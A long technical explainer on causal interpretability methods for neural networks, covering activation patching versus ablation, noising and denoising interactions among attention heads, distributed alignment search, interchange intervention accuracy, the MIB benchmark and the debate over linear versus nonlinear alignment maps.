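The effect of patching depends on the difference between the two prompts, while the effect of deletion depends on the carrier's level on one of them. A small effect from one therefore doesn't rule out a large effect from the other.

Suppose two carriers each have a weight of 1, and each has a value of 1 on a plural prompt and −0.5 on a singular one. The singular prompt's score is −1, so the model answers "is". Patching in one carrier from the plural prompt raises the score to 0.5 and changes the answer to "are". Deleting one carrier by setting it to 0 raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays "is". Patching either carrier is therefore sufficient to change the answer, but neither carrier is necessary for the original answer.

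Deleting a component can also change the answer when the component carries no information about number. Suppose a component adds 2 to the score on every prompt, and a plural prompt's total score is 1. Deleting the component lowers the score to -1 and changes the answer to "is". Patching it between the singular and plural prompts has no effect, because it holds the same value on both.

Replacing the carrier with its mean (mean ablation) avoids this second problem. If singular and plural prompts are equally common, and the carrier has one value for each, mean ablation moves the score half as far as patching does. The first problem remains, since in the two-carrier example the score would rise only to −0.25.

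Khemais observed a similar gap in a small transformer trained on a recall task. Patching the output of one MLP changed the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs, but ablating the weights that feed it left 57% of answers correct. The theorem assumes that carriers do not respond to changes in one another, but in a real network, self-repair can widen the gap.

### Interaction effects in patching

The direction of patching matters too. A researcher can start from the clean prompt and insert a component's value from a second prompt, which is called *noising*, or start from the second prompt and insert the clean value, which is called *denoising*. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two scores differ by an interaction effect, which measures how far the component's influence depends on the rest of the network:

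noising score = Y(clean) − Y(clean with the component from the second prompt),

denoising score = Y(second with the component from the clean prompt) − Y(second),

interaction = noising score − denoising score.

To see what the sign means, take two carriers that are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the second, and test one of them:

| Rule for the output | Noising score | Denoising score | Interaction |
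|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if either carrier is on | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 only if both are on | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| The number of carriers that are on | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising misses a component that carries the variable if another component can substitute for it, while denoising misses one that affects the output only in combination with another component. Most studies rank components by noising, so each component's score includes its interaction with the others.

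Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both scores on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the task with Mary and John. Name mover 9.9 had a denoising score of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, which left a noising score of 0.294. It ranked first of GPT-2 small's 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Four of the backup heads fell from ranks 4–12 by denoising to ranks 15–128 by noising. Ranking by denoising also missed some heads. Those that detect a repeated name scored close to zero because the second prompt contained three different names, so there was no repeat to detect.

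The interaction shrinks when the two prompts produce similar activations, and it vanishes where the later layers respond linearly. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.509 for the prompts about Mary and John. A researcher comparing "The keys near the cabinet" with "The key near the cabinet" can therefore expect noising and denoising to rank the heads similarly.

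This agreement doesn't rule out redundancy. In the three-carrier network, patching any one carrier changes nothing in either direction, so both scores and the interaction are zero. Patching two together does change the answer, because the whole effect comes from an interaction *between* the carriers, which only a joint intervention can reveal.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such interactions by ablating groups of heads. Three of the four backup heads that most resembled name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they seem to contribute alongside the name movers rather than replacing them. Head 10.2 behaved more like a true backup, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were not working. Head 11.2 went from harming the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

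Larger groups can interact even more strongly. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. A component's contribution can therefore change sign depending on which other components are intact, so every test result should be reported with that information.

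### The cost of searching subsets

For one head in a 26-head circuit, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets K of other heads to remove. If all 144 heads of GPT-2 small are candidates, there are about 10⁴³. Wang and colleagues mostly chose K by function, removing the other heads of the same type.

The same paper's test of completeness shows how much a partial search can miss. A circuit C is *complete* if it behaves like the full model M when the same set of components K is removed from both, so that |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small for every K. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads produced only small gaps. A greedy search, adding one head at a time to K to maximize the gap, found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. If a search covers only a few kinds of setting, failing to find one where a component matters is therefore weak evidence that it never matters.

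Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, reduce the cost by fixing K in advance. The researcher names a primary set S, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, the method measures the size of the change in the model's output when u is ablated, once with S present and once with S removed:

score(u) = effect of ablating u without S − effect of ablating u with S.

This takes two ablation runs per candidate, plus two reference runs, however large S is. Gong and colleagues also prove that some such comparison is necessary. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, derivative and zero effect under single ablation as an irrelevant component, so no score computed from those measurements can distinguish them.

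On the eight backup heads from Wang and colleagues, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941. The best score computed from the intact model reached 0.665 on the same measure. Using other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave only 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much the model was disrupted. However, the benchmark favors the method, because Wang and colleagues had picked these eight heads by their effect after the same knockout.

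Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads *change* their output to compensate. They removed the name movers but held the selected heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. The preference for the right name fell sharply, which is evidence of self-repair. If the heads had only been contributing in parallel, freezing them would have made no difference.

Group testing is another way to save runs. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) used it on a simulated fly nervous system. The method removes a large group of neurons at once, discards the whole group if the behaviour survives, and otherwise splits the group and tests the parts. Under ideal conditions, finding k necessary neurons among n candidates takes on the order of k log n tests, compared with n for removing them one at a time. In five of seven runs, the method reduced a simulated walking circuit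 to 148 neurons, the size of the published circuit, within 66 to 97 tests.

The ideal figure assumes that removing more neurons never helps, which Mahdavi and colleagues say is false for their system. The negative heads in GPT-2 small also break this assumption, since removing one can offset the loss of a useful head in the same group. Group testing also searches for a set that is enough for the behaviour, so it may discard one of two redundant carriers. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore measure pairs separately. They take the damage from removing both neurons and subtract the damage from removing each one alone. A positive result identifies neurons that look dispensable one at a time but are needed as a pair. Choosing pairs at random is inefficient. All 24 random pairs they tried in the walking circuit gave exactly zero.

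### Which settings should count

If an experimenter can set components to any value, almost any component can be made to affect the output. Suppose the fourth carrier has a weight of 0.01 instead of zero. An experimenter could set the first three carriers to 0.5, −0.5 and 0, so that they cancel out and the fourth alone decides between "is" and "are". But on real prompts the first three carriers hold only +1 or −1, so their sum is at least 1 in absolute value. Flipping the fourth carrier changes the total by only 0.02, which can't reverse its sign. Restricting each carrier to values it takes on ordinary inputs removes this false positive, and the first three carriers still pass.

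Ahmad and colleagues similarly limit their claim of a linear response to the range between a neuron's normal value and its value on the opposite statement. Beyond that range, the response levelled off, so a rule that held for natural values would have given wrong predictions for extreme ones.

Also requiring the *combination* of values to occur on some ordinary input would be too strict for redundant carriers. If the three carriers always agree on real prompts, this rule would exclude mixtures such as +1, −1, +1, and without them the test can't show that any single carrier contributes. The best solution is to look for real prompts on which the carriers disagree, perhaps because the nearest noun gives one of them the wrong value. If there are none, the experimenter has to combine values from different prompts and say so.

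The search can also make an irrelevant component appear to contribute, because even an irrelevant component's largest effect tends to be bigger over a thousand settings than over ten. Researchers should therefore run a search of the same size on each control component and build the reference distribution from the largest effects. This procedure combines the prior removals of Wang and colleagues with the statistical comparison of Shi and colleagues.

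For grammatical number, suppose a researcher has found several heads that seem to copy the subject's number to "cabinet". A test of one of them could run as follows:

1. Run "The key near the cabinet" and save the output of every candidate head.
2. Run "The keys near the cabinet" with a chosen set K of the other heads replaced by their saved singular outputs, and record the logit difference.
3. Repeat the run with the tested head replaced as well. The change in the logit difference is the head's contribution given K.
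4. Try every K of one or two heads, then larger sets chosen in advance by function.
5. Put control heads through the same steps, and repeat everything with the singular and plural prompts exchanged.

With ten candidate heads, the other nine give 9 sets of one head and 36 sets of two, so step 4 starts with 45 settings for each tested head. In step 2, the tested head may respond to changes in earlier heads. An extra run that holds the tested head at its original plural output shows how much of its contribution comes from that response.

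## Testing use by substituting another value

The hypothesis that a network uses a variable predicts which new answer the network will give when a researcher substitutes another value. If the researcher removes the variable instead, the hypothesis predicts only that the network will do worse, and many kinds of damage have that effect.

A post by the Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the third separately, and then adds the third to the intermediate sum. To test whether one unit holds the intermediate sum, a researcher takes three steps:

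1. Run the network on the *base* input, [1, 3, 5]. The intermediate sum should be 4, and the output is 9.
2. Run it on the *source* input, [4, 5, 6], and save the unit's value. The intermediate sum should be 9, and the output is 15.
3. Run it on [1, 3, 5] again with the saved value in the unit. The output should be 9 + 5 = 14.

Other hypotheses about the unit predict other outputs:

| What the unit holds | Output after the swap |
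|---|---|
| The first number | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The second number | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
| The sum of the first two | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The third number | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| The total | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

Removing the unit's information would cause errors under any of the first five hypotheses, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

A single output of 14 could still be a coincidence, and some pairs of inputs are weak tests. With [2, 2, 6] as the source, the intermediate sum is 4, the same as for the original input. The output should then stay at 9, so a unit that the network ignores would pass. A good test needs many pairs for which the rival hypotheses predict different outputs.

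### Substituting the subject's number

For grammatical number, the base can be "The keys near the cabinet" and the source "The key near the cabinets". If the carrier holds the subject's number, replacing its value in the base with its value from the source should move the preference from "are" to "is". If it holds the number of the nearest noun, the swap would insert "plural" and should, if anything, strengthen the preference for "are".

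This test is less decisive than the addition test because there are only two possible answers, so damage that made the model favour "is" on every prompt would look like a success. Exchanging the base and the source guards against this, since the same carrier should then move the preference from "is" to "are". The size of the change also helps, because losing the information should move the logit difference towards zero, while a successful substitution should move it past zero to about its usual value on singular prompts.

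### Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

In both examples, the hypothesis is a small causal model with its own variables, and the test compares that model with the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define what a perfect match would be. An *alignment* assigns a part of the network to each variable in the causal model. It also includes a function τ that translates the values in that part of the network into values of the variable. The causal model H is a *causal abstraction* of the network L if, for every input x and every intervention that sets I to i,

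τ(L[I ← i](x)) = H[τ(I ← i)](τ(x)).

The equation holds if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the causal model. In the addition example, the right-hand side is 14, and the experiment tests whether the left-hand side is also 14.

Trained networks rarely match a simple causal model in every case, so researchers report a proportion, the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

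IIA = swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output / all swaps.

A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have a low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because it may reach its answers by different steps from those in the causal model.

The score needs a baseline. If a researcher pairs singular and plural prompts at random, half the pairs have subjects of the same number, and the causal model predicts no change for them. Substituting activations that the network does not use would leave its output unchanged, which matches the prediction for those pairs and scores 50%. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with a predicted change avoids this problem.

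### Swapping all or part of an activation

The simplest swap replaces a whole activation, such as the residual stream vector at the last token. This transfers every difference between the two prompts that the vector holds at that layer. With "The key near the cabinets" as the source, the swap inserts the subject's number, the nearest noun's number and the identity of the word "cabinets". If the answer changes, some difference between the prompts passes through that position, but the swap doesn't identify which one. Using "The key near the cabinet" as the source rules out the second noun as an explanation. Closely matched prompts are harder to build for variables that always change with others.

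Swapping single neurons is more selective, but it assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues built a two-neuron network that computes "A and B" perfectly, with each neuron holding a mixture of A and B. Suppose A is false and B is true in the base input, and both are true in the source input. Swapping A should change the answer to "true", but swapping the first neuron leaves it at "false". Rotating the two-dimensional activation by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that each hold one variable, and swapping the first coordinate then gives the right answer.

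*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, write the new activation as

h′ = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh_base + DQh_source].

Here Q is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest. The formula rotates both activations, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and rotates the result back.

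Suppose an activation has two neurons. Its coordinate along (0.6, 0.8) represents the subject's grammatical number, and its coordinate along (−0.8, 0.6) represents the nearest noun's. Each coordinate is 5 for plural and −5 for singular. The base has a plural subject and a singular nearest noun, so its activation is (7, 1). The source has a singular subject and a plural nearest noun, so its activation is (−7, −1).

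| Swap | New activation | Subject's number | Nearest noun's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 1) | 5 | −5 |
| Whole activation | (−7, −1) | −5 | 5 |
| First neuron | (−7, 1) | −3.4 | 6.2 |
| Second neuron | (7, −1) | 3.4 | −6.2 |
| Subject coordinate after rotation | (1, −7) | −5 | −5 |

Only the last swap changes the subject's number and leaves the other noun alone.

#### Training and testing the rotation

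To find Q, a researcher takes many pairs of base and source inputs and uses the causal model to work out the right output after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to minimise

Σ CE(network's output after the swap, causal model's output after the swap),

where CE is the cross-entropy and the sum runs over the training pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher sets the number of swapped coordinates in advance, usually by trying several.

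Distributed alignment search (DAS) is flexible enough that it can fit chance patterns in the training pairs. Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on their task. DAS couldn't raise the interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because there was more random structure to search. Researchers should therefore calculate the final score on pairs not used in the search. For grammatical number, those pairs should also contain new nouns, since familiar nouns in new combinations are an easier test.

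The 2023 paper's main results are the best accuracies from three runs, measured on training pairs. One network judged whether (w = x) = (y = z), meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With a causal model that computes both equalities, DAS reached 100% in a layer of 16 neurons, and a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. A causal model that instead stores the identity of the first object scored about 50%, which is chance.

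In BERT, DAS also reached 100% for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second search within the same subspace found parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97–98%. The swap had worked by transferring both identities, from which later layers could compute the relation. So even a perfect score doesn't always show which variable the subspace holds. The same check on the equality network scored 51%, so that network seems to store the relation itself.

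### Mean differences and added vectors

Another method takes less computation at the time of the test because it needs no source input. The researcher averages the activations over many singular prompts, subtracts the average over many plural ones, and adds the difference to the base activations. In the two-neuron example, if the nearest noun's number varies independently, the difference is (−6, −8), which turns (7, 1) into (1, −7), the same result as the subspace swap.

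But if the two nouns always agree in number in the sample, the difference becomes (2, −14). Adding it moves the nearest noun's coordinate from −5 to −15, a value that no ordinary prompt produces. The shift is also the same regardless of the base's current value. If the subject is already singular, a swap with another singular prompt leaves the subject's coordinate at −5, while even the balanced shift moves it to −15.

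*Steering* adds a vector at a chosen strength, usually to make a model write about a certain topic or in a certain way. Its standard evaluations measure something different from IIA. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B while the models continued the words "I think that". They tried 15 strengths for each vector, and another language model rated whether the continuations matched the intended concept and read fluently. They used the score from each vector's best strength. Prompting, which changes no activations directly, beat every method that learned its features without labels.

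Such a score measures how well a vector controls the text, not whether a particular value produces a particular answer. Choosing the best of 15 strengths also gives each vector 15 chances to succeed.

Steering mainly tests the receiver, meaning the later layers, which may respond to a vector that the earlier layers, the sender, never produce. Swapping in a value that the earlier layers computed from a real input also tests how the sender encodes the variable. This advantage is smaller when only a subspace is swapped, because the combination of swapped and unswapped coordinates may not occur on any real input.

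| Intervention | New activation | What success can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-activation patching | h_source | Information that affects the answer passes through this place | Which difference between the inputs matters |
| Subspace swap | The DAS formula above | The chosen coordinates affect the answer as the causal model predicts | Whether they hold only that variable |
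| Mean-difference shift | h_base + mean_singular − mean_plural | The average difference between the groups moves the answer in the predicted direction | Whether the groups differ in other ways, and whether the size of the shift is natural |
| Steering | h_base + αv | Later layers respond to the vector v at strength α | Whether the network uses v on ordinary inputs |

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) brings patching, DAS and steering into one mathematical theory. Using this theory, researchers can test a steering vector more strictly by writing down a causal model and the answers it predicts for each steering strength before running the experiment.

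### Number variables in small networks

Grant and colleagues used substitution to find out how small networks count. Each network saw 1 to 20 demonstration tokens and then a trigger token. It had to produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, followed by an end token. All the networks reached over 99% accuracy before the tests.

Some of the networks were recurrent (GRUs and LSTMs). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a hidden state at each step. Earlier tokens can affect later predictions only through this state, so the boundary between sender and receiver is unusually clear.

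The main hypothesis had two variables. *Count* goes up with each demonstration token and down with each response, while *Phase* records whether the trigger has appeared. Suppose the base run has three responses left to produce and the source run has seven. If only Count is swapped, the network should produce exactly seven more responses and then stop. A trial counted as correct only if the network got all of these tokens right, so a swap that merely disrupted the network would rarely pass. Grant and colleagues trained each rotation on 10,000 swaps and used 1,000 held-out swaps each for validation and testing.

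In recurrent networks with different demonstration and response tokens, Count and Phase had higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) than the variables of an alternative program that counts demonstrations and responses separately. These results depended on swapping a learned subspace rather than individual neurons. In an LSTM with 20 neurons, two neurons closely tracked the count, but swapping both produced the predicted behaviour in only 39.9% of trials, and the errors had no consistent pattern.

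The swaps worked gradually less well as the numbers got larger and the swapped values got further apart. Grant and colleagues conclude that the variable is graded, more like a position on a scale than a discrete symbol. They also note that small numbers were more common both in the networks' training and in the swaps used to fit the rotation. Some of the decline may therefore come from the rotation being less accurate for large numbers.

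When the demonstration and response tokens were identical, rotations scored fairly low. A more flexible linear map scored above 95% in GRUs for both programs, so its score is weaker evidence for either one.

The two-layer transformers gave a different result. Grant and colleagues replaced the whole vector at the latest token after the first layer with one from another sequence. If that vector had held a running count, the network should have continued from the other sequence's count, but in 96.4% of trials it carried on with the original sequence's behaviour. A full swap is more informative here than a subspace swap because it would have transferred a running count stored in any direction of the vector.

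They then tested whether the network recomputes the count at every step by adding +1 for each demonstration token and −1 for each response token. Swapping a token's value had an IIA of 80.0%. This rose to 93.5% in transformers trained on sequences with meaningless tokens mixed in, which prevented them from using a token's position in place of the count. The swaps thus showed that two networks with nearly perfect accuracy can use different variables.

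### The MIB benchmark

These networks were small, and the researchers had designed their tasks. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on pretrained language models. In its causal-variable track, each method takes a causal model and pairs of prompts and must locate the matching part of an activation. The score for most tasks is IIA. The benchmark excludes any pair with a prompt the language model gets wrong.

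In one multiple-choice task, a prompt states that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with "brown" as option D. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer, here fourth, and then looks up the letter at that position. A source prompt might label its options P, Q, R and S and have its right answer second. Substituting the source's position into the first prompt's run should then make the model answer B, while substituting the source's letter should make it answer Q. Another task, RAVEL, asks for the country, continent or language of a city.

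The researchers who ran a 2025 competition on the benchmark, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the original scores along with two new extensions of DAS from one team. These are percentages for Llama-3.1 8B, a model from 2024, at the best layer for each method:

| Variable | Whole vector | Selected neurons | DAS | Better DAS extension |
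|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer | 68 | 73 | 91 | 94 |
| Letter of the answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Continent of a city | 62 | 80 | 83 | 89 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 59 | 64 | 79 |
| Language of a city | 57 | 64 | 70 | 79 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 45 | 58 | 65 | 65 |

In the first two rows, a full swap at its best layer transfers the letter every time but does much worse on the position. *MIB* attributes the full swap's poor average across layers to using the same features for both variables. DAS does well on both because it can choose a different subspace for each. It also has an advantage because it is the only original method that uses the causal model to construct its features and not just to select them.

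The extensions add nonlinear functions during training, and they improved most on the city tasks. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible maps may find variables that the model doesn't contain, and they call for more controls.

Features learned without labels sometimes do as well as DAS. Shafran and colleagues divided activations into regions, each with its own directions of variation, and used the causal model to select among these features. For a city's continent, their method scored 81.6% in Llama-3.1, against 81.1% for DAS. This small lead is weak evidence that their method is better, because they measured it on validation data and took the DAS score from the benchmark's paper. For the answer's position, their method scored only 70.5%, against 91.7% for DAS.

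The carry is the least successful case. The causal model is the method taught in school, which carries a 1 when the last digits add up to 10 or more. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Half of the benchmark's pairs for this task are random, and in about half of those the swap should leave the answer unchanged. In the non-random half, the carry always differs and much else stays the same. A swap that did nothing would therefore score about 25%. In one non-random pair, swapping the carry from 11 + 71 into 17 + 75 should change the answer from 92 to 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so copying the whole answer would pass. If the other pairs of this kind are similar, copying the answer every time would score about 50%. DAS scores 65% in Llama-3.1 and 69% in Gemma-2,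 which is above both baselines but well below 100%.

*MIB* suggests that these models may have no carry variable or may store it in a nonlinear form. A low IIA can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures the causal model and the map to the activations together.

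## Choosing how activations are mapped to the variable

Every substitution test relies on an *alignment map*, a function φ that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. In distributed alignment search (DAS), φ is a rotation. The general form of the swap is

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source)).

The map has to be one-to-one so that φ⁻¹ exists. Researchers choose a family of maps before the search begins, and each family assumes something about how networks store variables:

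| Family of maps | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Identity, φ(h) = h | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Rotations and other invertible linear maps | Each variable has its own directions, which can cut across neurons |
| Invertible nonlinear maps | A variable can take any form in the activation |

The second assumption is the *linear representation hypothesis*, and most published tests depend on it.

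### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on φ, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
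- At every layer, some activation makes the later layers give each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a separate neuron for each variable and at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, and they found that no two of 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network produced identical activations. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

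The map in the proof works like a lookup table. Suppose a network stores the subject's number directly, and we test it on four prompts: "The key near the cabinet", "The key near the cabinets", "The keys near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinets". A false algorithm first checks whether the two nouns match in number. It then assigns the subject the second noun's number if they match and the opposite number if they don't. This algorithm picks the right verb for all four prompts, although the network never computes whether the nouns match.

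Let φ recode the activation for prompt 1 as (1, 1), for prompt 2 as (2, 2), and so on. The first coordinate is supposed to hold the match, and the second everything else. Either coordinate identifies the prompt, so the first does determine whether the nouns match. Swapping it from prompt 1 into prompt 3 gives (1, 3), a code that no real prompt produces. We can therefore let φ⁻¹ turn this code into any unused activation, and we choose one that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. With prompt 3 as the base, the table looks like this:

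| Source | Code after the swap | Do the source's nouns match? | Algorithm's answer | φ⁻¹ returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | Yes | "is" | An activation that produces "is" |
| 2 | (2, 3) | No | "are" | An activation that produces "are" |
| 3 | (3, 3) | No | "are" | The original activation |
| 4 | (4, 3) | Yes | "is" | Another activation that produces "is" |

Once we fill in the table for all 16 pairs, the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The true variable, the subject's number, would get the same score with a different table. The mapping φ⁻¹ combines the match with the nearest noun, and the network only turns the result into a verb.

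The proof extends this to infinitely many inputs. There are more real numbers than inputs, so a single coordinate can hold a different code for every input. The later layers are continuous, so any activation that clearly produces an answer is surrounded by a region of activations that produce the same answer, and the table always has enough entries. The fifth assumption covers cases like the third row, where the swap changes nothing and the network's own answer must be correct.

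A linear map can't reproduce this table. Swapping the match from prompt 4 into prompt 3 should change "are" to "is", and so should the reverse swap. But under a linear map, exchanging the base and the source reverses the change to the activation. If the later layers read the subject's number along one direction, one swap raises the reading and the other lowers it.

### Nonlinear maps in practice

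The theorem doesn't show whether training could find such a map. To test this, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as φ and scored it on new pairs of inputs.

They first returned to the task of judging whether (w = x) = (y = z), using a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it was close to 100% in every layer. The choice of map therefore affected which layers appeared to hold the variables. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

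One algorithm, whose only variable was the identity of the first object, scored about 50% with every kind of map. When the researchers trained the nonlinear map on only 1,000 pairs, it reached over 99% on those same pairs, but with 1.28 million pairs it stayed at or below 55% even on the training data. They suggest that the map was too small to hold the necessary table.

The next experiments used four Pythia language models from 2023, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and prompts like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's variable was which of the two names the sentence repeats. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes, though only the two larger models learn the task when trained. The untrained models break the theorem's fifth assumption, but the experiments scored only runs with a swap, so the models' answers without a swap didn't count.

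Sutter and colleagues also trained small networks to use a known algorithm, which made it possible to test a wrong one. The inputs were three pairs of objects. If p, q and r record whether the first, second and third pairs match, the right answer is

(p and q) or (q and r) = q and (p or r).

The two sides always agree, but they have different intermediate steps. Half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap that did nothing would score 50%. These are the approximate accuracies in the second layer, where the researchers had trained the networks to hold the steps:

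| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Right algorithm, linear map | Wrong algorithm, linear map | Wrong algorithm, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | 100% | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| q and (p or r) | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The linear maps picked out the right algorithm both times, while the nonlinear maps could hardly tell the two apart.

### The cost of assuming linearity

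Linear maps keep the test from being trivial, but they can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and non-linear maps the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

Some networks store variables nonlinearly. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the length of the vector along that direction. If a symbol appeared twice, the networks stored both occurrences along the same direction, so no subspace contained only the symbol at one position.

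The evidence from large language models is less clear. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. But a linear map can still capture some curved arrangements. For example, a rotation can isolate the plane that contains a circle, and an intervention can then replace both coordinates in that plane. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* states that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. However, most searches have used linear maps, which would tend to miss such a variable.

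Linear maps can also produce false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the absurd rule that a verb is singular after "The man next to the counter" and plural after "The woman next to the counter". They found linear maps in Pythia-1b under which swapping the subject's gender changed the preferred number of the verb.

Suppose coordinate g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" but has no effect on later layers. Coordinate v sets the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Both prompts have v = −1. A linear map can read the difference in g and also add it to v. Swapping from the "woman" prompt into the "man" prompt then gives v = −1 + 2 = 1, and the model outputs "are". A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so here it could raise v to at most 0. Rotations are therefore safer, but the paper proves that they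 can create the same illusion under stricter conditions.

The same method may explain a success with the carry in two-digit addition, where DAS had scored poorly in Llama-3.1. Applying a small linear step to just two coordinates after the rotation made the swaps work much better. But removing those two dimensions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Self-repair could hide some of the damage, but the result gives little reason to think the model normally uses those dimensions.

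### Which maps should count

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem. It holds that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps. If any map is allowed, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm that solves its task. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy when they argued that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to compute something. The paper replies that even a contrived map gives a researcher control over the network's answers, which is what an interventionist account requires for a causal explanation, though the explanation may still be poor.

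This matters for representation because an internal state gets at least part of its content from its role in an algorithm. If any map counts, the network in the lookup-table example represents whether the two nouns match, as well as the variables of every other algorithm that solves the task. The paper also describes a circuit with no unit for "the two shapes are the same". A one-to-one recoding supplies that variable, but a researcher can set it only by replacing the functions of two units. The supposed representation is then an operation on the circuit rather than a state the circuit can be in.

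#### New inputs

The paper's main requirement is that an explanation predict behaviour beyond the cases used to find it. If a child compares shapes and facial expressions by checking for sameness, that algorithm should still work when arrows replace the faces, whereas a lookup table of the original comparisons would have no entries for arrows.

Sutter and colleagues found support for this requirement when they trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another. Even nonlinear maps failed on the untrained Pythia-410m, while on the trained model a nonlinear map still scored 100% and a linear map did reasonably well. The earlier perfect scores on untrained models probably depended on testing the maps with the same names they were trained on.

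But new inputs don't solve the whole problem. The objects in the equality task were random vectors, so the test inputs were new, yet the untrained network still scored over 80%. The wrong algorithms in the three-pair task also passed on new inputs. A flexible map can learn a general rule and carry out the algorithm itself on any input of the same kind. The test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters, as new names do.

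*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also claims that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the contrived maps even with multilayered reversible networks. This is true for the algorithm based on the first object's identity, but they did learn maps for most of the other algorithms they tested.

#### Simpler maps

Another response is to limit the map's complexity or report accuracy at several levels of it. Pythia-410m starts to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. The simpler maps' accuracy therefore depended more on what the model had learned.

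There is no agreed point at which a map becomes too complex. Research on probes has produced only partial answers to the same question, such as control tasks and measures of description length. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but admit they can't justify this formally. A low score from a complex map doesn't prove much either, because such maps are hard to train. In one case, the loss barely moved for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly dropped.

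#### Maps that fit the receiver

The limit on the mapping could instead come from what the network's later layers can compute. If they can't compute a function of the activation, they can't be using a variable that only this function reveals. Neuroscientists often defend linear decoding on the grounds that a downstream system can easily read out linearly available information. The idea is close to Harding's requirement that probes be plausible stand-ins for the receiver.

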